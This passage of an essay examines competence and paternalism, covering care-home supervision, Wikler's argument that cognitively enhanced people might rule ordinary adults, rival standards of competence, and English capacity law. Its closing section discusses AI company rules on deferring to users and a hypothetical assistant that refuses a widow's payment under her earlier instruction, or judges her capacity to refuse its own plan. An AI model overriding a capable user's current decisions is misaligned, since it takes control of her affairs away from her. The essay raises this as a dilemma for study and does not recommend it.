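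Someone can agree with the justices that the widow's contentment matters and still want the visits to continue. If she says she likes the care home, that is a good reason to let her stay, but a much weaker reason to stop checking whether she still likes it a year later, whether staff have started sedating her, or whether she could now manage at home with more help. Parliament could require regular independent visits to everyone whom staff supervise continuously and do not allow to leave, without classifying them all as detained. The visits would cost money and some residents would find them intrusive, but they would not depend on a care home's opinion of how happy its residents are.

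## Competence measured against a far more capable decision-maker

Ordinary adults count as competent to run their own lives because they are about as able as other adults. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether they would still count as competent if people with far better minds lived alongside them. People of ordinary ability now restrict some people with intellectual disabilities for their own good, so perhaps much abler people could do the same to everyone else.

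### Wikler's argument

Wikler raised the problem in 1979, in an article about paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities. About thirty years later he returned to it in a chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other means to improve healthy people's mental abilities. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise the chapter in their introduction to the book that contains it. Set out as premises, the argument is:

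1. Some adults have such limited mental abilities that other people may restrict their liberty for their own good.
2. Other people may do this because they are so much abler.
3. Enhanced people could one day exceed ordinary adults by as much as ordinary adults exceed the people they now restrict.
4. Enhanced people could therefore restrict ordinary adults for their own good.

The restrictions Bostrom and Savulescu have in mind are serious: bars on voting and on some financial decisions, and limits on freedom of movement.

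The UN disability committee holds that nobody may take decisions away from a disabled adult because of her mental abilities. Anyone who agrees can reject the first premise, since enhanced people would then have no precedent for taking decisions away from unenhanced people. But the committee's view makes it hard to justify treating the delirious widow who pulls out her drip, and most people who reject the view for that reason will accept the first premise in some form.

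The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Wikler did not think that equal rights depend on equal mental capacities. He distinguished the false claim that everyone has the same capacities from the claim that all competent people should have the same civic status, which may well be true. Present practice also counts against the premise. An adult with an IQ of 130 is as many points above the average as one with an IQ of 70 is below it, yet nobody thinks the person with the higher IQ may take charge of an average person's savings. Someone who accepts the premise could reply that 30 points is too small a gap and that enhancement would produce a bigger one, but they would still have to explain why a bigger gap gives a person authority over others when this one gives none.

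Bostrom and Savulescu call Wikler's answer "a tentative yes". He thought that, at least in some circumstances, a population of cognitively superior people might have a duty to treat ordinary people paternalistically. If they had a duty to intervene, and not just permission, then leaving ordinary people alone would be neglect, as it is when a council dismisses a man's squalid living conditions as a lifestyle choice.

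Which circumstances would justify this depends on what competence is. Wikler contrasted a relativistic view of competence with a threshold view, and his later chapter *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010) has a section titled "Two Conceptions of Competence". He also compared life on a farm with life in a modern city, where intelligence is a bigger advantage. The comparison suggests how ordinary people could lose their standing even if nobody ranked them against anyone else.

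### One ordinary adult under three standards

Suppose a score measures how well people can manage their own money. An ordinary adult scores 100, a woman with an intellectual disability scores 50, and an enhanced adult scores 200. Lawmakers could use any of these rules to decide who may manage her own money:

- **A fixed threshold:** anyone who scores at least 60 may do so.
- **A relative standard:** she must score at least 60% of what a typical member of the ablest group scores.
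- **A society-set threshold:** she must score high enough to manage money safely in the society she lives in.

The ordinary adult scores 100 throughout, but her rights change with her surroundings:

| Situation | Fixed threshold | Relative standard | Society-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is enhanced, and managing money takes 60 | Keeps the right | Keeps it (100%) | Keeps it |
| Enhanced people arrive, but managing money still takes 60 | Keeps it | Loses it (50%) | Keeps it |
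| Enhanced people redesign banking, and managing money takes 130 | Keeps it | Loses it (50%) | Loses it |
| Enhanced people move away, but their banking system remains | Keeps it | Keeps it (100%) | Loses it |
| Enhanced people stay, and good explanations cut the 130 to 90 | Keeps it | Loses it (50%) | Keeps it |

Under the relative standard, she loses the right as soon as abler people arrive, even if they change nothing in her life. Under the society-set threshold, she loses it only if they make banking too hard for her. She then fails because she cannot do what the task requires, just as the woman who scores 50 does today, who would pass on a farm where managing money took only 40.

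A fixed threshold may leave the ordinary adult with a right she cannot use, even though it looks like the safest option for her. If banking came to require an IQ of 130, she could still legally sign any loan agreement, but she might understand none of them. She may not have chosen the loan she signed for, just as a man who mistakes a surgical consent form for a raffle entry has not chosen surgery. If the reason for a minimum is that people need some understanding of a decision to make it, we should expect that minimum to rise as decisions get harder.

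Something similar can happen without enhanced people. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes Medhi, an imaginary man with moderate dementia who has given blood for many years and knows what it involves. His donation centre has started collecting plasma too, and a nurse explains the difference, but Medhi cannot remember it for long enough to compare the two. Under the test of capacity that many American doctors use, he would therefore be unable to consent to giving blood, which Bromwich and Millum find counterintuitive. Medhi only wants to do what he has always done, but the new option has made his decision harder by adding a comparison he would not otherwise have had to make.

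A threshold set by society therefore has to apply to one decision at a time. Medhi may be unable to choose between blood and plasma but still able to agree to the familiar needle. Likewise, enhanced people might make investment too difficult for an ordinary adult without making it any harder for her to decide where to live or whom to marry.

### What liberals can reply

One reply to Wikler, from Mill's tradition of classical liberalism, is that competent people may restrict incompetent people for their own good, but that this does not entitle enhanced people to restrict ordinary ones. On this view, ordinary adults are already competent and remain so even when others are more capable.

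Mill's test for liberty was whether people could improve through free and equal discussion. An ordinary adult can listen to an argument and change her mind, and the presence of a better arguer doesn't take away that ability. It is less clear that a discussion between the two would be equal. Chatbots can already shift people's political opinions in nine minutes, and someone who scored 200 might be able to talk an ordinary adult into nearly anything.

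The liberal reply works well against a relative standard of competence but less well against a threshold set by society. A liberal who lets competent people restrict incompetent ones has to say what competence is. If it means being able to manage in the society one lives in, an ordinary adult is not competent to handle money once banking requires an IQ of 130. The liberal's own rule would then let enhanced people take over that adult's bank account.

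Bromwich and Millum's account of competence gives liberals a definition that depends less on how hard society is to live in. They think "competence" covers two rights that philosophers usually treat as one. The first is the power to change what other people may do to you, for example by consenting to an operation that would otherwise be an assault. The second is a claim against paternalistic interference with your decisions. In their view, the power requires only the capacity to value things, while the claim requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for your decisions.

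Bromwich and Millum use the case of Donna Rayhons, an American woman with severe dementia who was always pleased to see her husband, Henry. Her nursing home advised him not to have sex with her. Prosecutors later charged him with doing so, but he was acquitted when they could not prove that it had happened. On Bromwich and Millum's account, if Donna could still value things, she could consent to sex with Henry. But if she could no longer be responsible for her decisions, she had no claim against interference from her carers, who had to consider whether sex with him was in her overall interests.

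Neither right depends on other people's abilities. An ordinary adult who can take responsibility for how she uses her savings can still do so even if her enhanced neighbour would have invested them better. This answers Wikler's second premise better than pointing out that she scores above some minimum, because it gives a reason for having the minimum.

However, people are usually less responsible for choices they had no real chance of understanding. If she can't understand the loan agreement, her claim against interference with that decision is weaker. But she would keep the claim for every decision she could still be responsible for, and even where she lost it, she would keep the power to consent as long as she could value things. On this account, if society became harder to understand, ordinary people could lose some of their protection from paternalism without becoming wards.

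### Knowing better, and by enough

The philosopher David Estlund denies that superior knowledge is enough to give someone authority. But in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares paternalism with epistocracy (roughly, political rule by the wise), he argues that taking charge is plausibly justified in both cases if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. He thinks this may partly explain why adults are permitted to govern children in ways they are not permitted to govern each other.

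If competence means success by a person's own standards, there is a limit to how much a more capable decision-maker can improve on her choices. Suppose a share *p* of her decisions turn out well for her, and a share *q* would turn out well if someone else made them. Taking over improves the success rate by *q* − *p*, which cannot exceed 1 − *p* because *q* cannot exceed 1. If a toddler would choose well 5% of the time, an excellent parent could add up to 95 percentage points. If an ordinary adult chooses well 80% of the time, nobody, however intelligent, could add more than 20.

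This limit protects people only while they are doing reasonably well. If society became so hard to live in that the ordinary adult's success rate fell to 30%, an abler decision-maker could raise it by up to 70 percentage points. The adult's own rate would also be closer to "low enough", so both of Estlund's conditions would count against her.

The calculation also treats all successes as equal, but an abler decision-maker might find outcomes she would never have thought of, such as a cure for her illness. The abler person can usually offer her the cure without forcing her to take it, so the case for taking over depends on how much better things would go if that person decided for her instead of only advising her. If she usually takes good advice, the difference will be small.

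The protection ordinary adults have depends on how Estlund's two conditions fit together. If "low enough" is a fixed level, an adult above it is protected from having someone else take charge, however much better that person's decisions would be. If a bigger improvement can make up for a higher level of competence, a sufficiently capable decision-maker could take charge of almost anyone who was still making serious mistakes. The standard would then be partly relative. The comparison with children doesn't rule this out, because children are both less competent and much worse at deciding than their parents.

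Estlund also points out that a right to individual self-rule does not by itself determine when a difference in competence is big enough to justify paternalism. Likewise, a right to collective self-rule does not by itself determine when the difference is big enough to justify government by the wise. Liberals therefore cannot answer Wikler just by repeating that adults have a right to run their own lives, because he was asking who has that right and why.

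### Who makes society hard to live in

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives some reasons to worry less about enhancement. According to *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, he criticises other writers for assuming that enhancement would mainly benefit the enhanced person, by helping them beat others to jobs and prizes. He thinks that some enhancements would make people more productive and so benefit everyone, as education and better farming methods did. For example, an ordinary adult who cannot follow an enhanced chemist's work could still take the medicine it led to.

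That is a good argument against banning enhancement, but it does not show whether ordinary people would keep control of their lives, since even rich people can have guardians.

Buchanan's argument is more relevant to Wikler's problem. He argues that a society partly determines who is disabled through its main institutions and ways of working together, which he calls the dominant cooperative scheme. Severe dyslexia hardly matters in a village where nobody reads, but it can keep someone out of most office jobs. Buchanan treats the choice of scheme as a question of justice because some people would gain from a more productive scheme, while others could not take part in it.

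On this view, enhanced people caused the rise from 60 to 130 in the banking example by redesigning banking. If they then took over ordinary people's accounts because ordinary people could not manage them, they would be relying on an incapacity they had helped to create. KK, who wanted to leave her nursing home, was in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the council had not worked out what support she could have at home.

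However, ordinary people could not reasonably demand that everyone else keep life simple for their sake. Suppose a society has 90 enhanced people and 10 ordinary ones. A new banking system gives each enhanced person 10 units of benefit, or 900 in all, and leaves each ordinary person 50 units worse off, or 500 in all. Keeping the old system would spare the 10 that loss but deprive the others of a larger gain. But suppose a separate, simple banking service for the 10 would cost 200 units and remove their loss entirely. If the enhanced people paid for it, they would still be 700 units better off, and nobody would have to lose control of their money.

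The figures are invented, and a simple service might sometimes cost more than the new system gained. Even so, the example shows why the enhanced majority could not justify taking over ordinary people's decisions just by showing that those people cannot manage the new system. The majority would also have to show that it could not simplify the system or provide another one. The MCA's duty to take all practicable steps to help a person decide is a modest version of this requirement.

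Whether an enhanced majority would pay for a simple service depends more on its character than on its intelligence. Jefferson and colleagues think that biomedical enhancement could strengthen civic virtues such as tolerance and willingness to reason with people who disagree. They write, "A liberal society should offer opportunity, not enforce outcome." But they accept that worries about solidarity would be justified if people enhanced only their cognitive abilities. They also discuss the danger that unequal access could produce an elite that used its political expertise to serve itself.

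### People who refuse enhancement

Some people might be unenhanced because they had refused enhancement. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how this could happen in what he calls a decent state. He assumes that genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and clearly good for those who have them. The state recommends them and may pay for them, but does not force anyone to accept them. His only pessimistic assumption is that many people distrust the government, companies and scientists, as they do in many Western countries now.

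Bognar thinks this distrust could lead to knowledge resistance, in which people reject or avoid good evidence. His example is the refusal of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Most people cannot check the genetics and must rely on someone they trust. Some would believe that changing a person's genes destroys their human dignity, or that what is natural is safe. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so an improvement to a healthy child may look like an unnecessary gamble. Politicians could exploit these fears until whole groups rejected the technology.

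Bognar expects enhanced families to become healthier, cleverer and richer over generations, while the prospects of families that refuse enhancement shrink. If, for example, each enhanced generation is 10% abler than the one before and refusing families stay the same, the refusers will have 62% of the enhanced group's ability after five generations (1/1.1⁵) and 56% after six (1/1.1⁶). Under a relative standard that requires 60%, the sixth generation of refusers would lose rights that the fifth had kept, although both generations were equally able.

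This scenario makes the right to make unwise decisions harder to defend. A woman who refuses enhancement for herself bears most of the consequences, and the MCA would protect her refusal as it protects a refusal of dialysis. But when parents refuse it for their future children, the children bear the consequences. If the threshold for managing one's affairs later rose, those children could lose their right to decide for themselves because of their parents' choice.

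This does not mean that the state should force people to accept enhancement, and Bognar's decent state would not. His readers know that the refusers are wrong because he stipulates the benefits, but the refusers do not know this, and some of their distrust might be reasonable if officials had misled them before. Others might understand the benefits and still prefer children like themselves, which is a difference in values rather than an error. The state also could not fairly cite a refusal as proof of incompetence. Sudiksha Thirumalesh's disbelief of her doctors did not settle whether she had capacity, although the first judge was satisfied that they were right.

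The scenario also gives an enhanced majority reason to be cautious about taking over ordinary people's decisions for their own good. Compulsion would seem to confirm the refusers' suspicions. They might then avoid doctors, banks and advisers who could have helped them, so taking over would do less good than one would predict from ability alone.

### What present law would do

Under the MCA, Wikler's conclusion would not apply to an ordinary adult. Having a more capable neighbour is not an impairment of the mind or brain, so it cannot make her lack capacity. A computer that predicted every consequence of her choice would not raise the standard she has to meet either, because assessors must compare her with ordinary adults.

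Both protections assume that most minds are like hers. "Impairment" means little without some idea of how a mind normally works. A doctor today would not call an average memory impaired, but might well call the same memory impaired in a population where nearly everyone remembered every page they had read. The ruling on Tony, the deaf man, shows that judges can already be flexible about what counts as an impairment.

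The ordinary-adult benchmark could move in the same way. If most people were enhanced, a judge who asked what people of full capacity typically foresee might have enhanced people in mind. The benchmark protects ordinary adults from being compared with a few geniuses or with machines, but it could work against them if most other adults were enhanced. This makes it more like a relative standard than the fixed threshold it appears to be. A judge could resist the shift by holding that the benchmark is the ability people need to live an adult life, rather than the ability most of them have, but the threshold would then depend on how hard adult life had become.

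Parliament could also change the Act, perhaps for good reasons. The impairment requirement singles out disabled people, so dropping it would make the law fairer to them, and Ireland already manages without one. But the requirement also protects people who have no impairment, and they might one day need that protection. Under the Irish test, a judge could in principle find that a healthy adult lacked capacity for a decision that was too complicated for her even with help. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in the Act that a person does not lack capacity merely because somebody or something else would decide better.

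A rule like that would deal with a relative standard. If society sets the threshold, the law would also have to limit how complicated ordinary decisions become, for example by requiring banks to offer a loan that an ordinary adult could understand.

### The rules AI companies write

Enhanced people are still hypothetical, but more than a billion people already use AI systems every month. Some of those systems can answer questions about medicine, law or money far better than their users can. The companies that build them have written rules about how far the systems should defer to users.

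In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic told them to weigh a user's welfare against her autonomy when she wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to herself, and generally to favour her autonomy. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to steer users to serve the models' own agenda. Under rules like these, a chatbot could warn the widow about her stairs and then help her plan to stay at home. The gas is a harder case because an explosion could also kill her neighbours.

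Neither rule requires the user to be as capable as the model, so both fit a threshold standard. But they are company policies, which the companies can rewrite, and they give users no legal rights. They also govern systems that mostly give advice or carry out requests. A rule to respect someone's choices would matter more if the system controlled her bank account or her front door.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system pushed users towards hidden values and presented the pushing as kindness. To guard against this, they want individual users and communities to decide which goals the system pursues. A user might choose a system that simply follows instructions or one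 that holds her to her long-term aims.

Laukkonen and colleagues call the acceptable kind of help "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. They contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Most of what Wikler's enhanced majority might do would not count as consented guidance, since ordinary people would not have authorised it.

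Earlier consent is less helpful when a user changes her mind. Suppose a widow, while she has capacity, tells an AI assistant to block any payment over £1,000 because she fears fraud. Six months later she wants to give her grandson £5,000. If the assistant pays at once, it offers little protection against a fraudster who has persuaded her to ask. If it refuses, it is enforcing a Ulysses contract, an advance commitment meant to bind her later self, against someone who may still have capacity and may have a new reason to spend her money. Her earlier consent does not determine which of her two instructions the assistant should follow.

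Another difficulty with letting communities choose goals is that a community and its members may disagree. The widow's care home might choose an assistant that puts physical safety first, while she would choose one that helped her get out into the garden. Both would have a claim to decide, and one would have to give way.

Consented guidance also requires a user who can consent. If the widow's dementia got worse, someone would have to judge whether she could still authorise the assistant or switch it off. The assistant might have years of conversations with her to draw on and might well make the most accurate assessment. But it would be assessing whether she could refuse its own plan, like the hospital doctor who wants to give her antibiotics.
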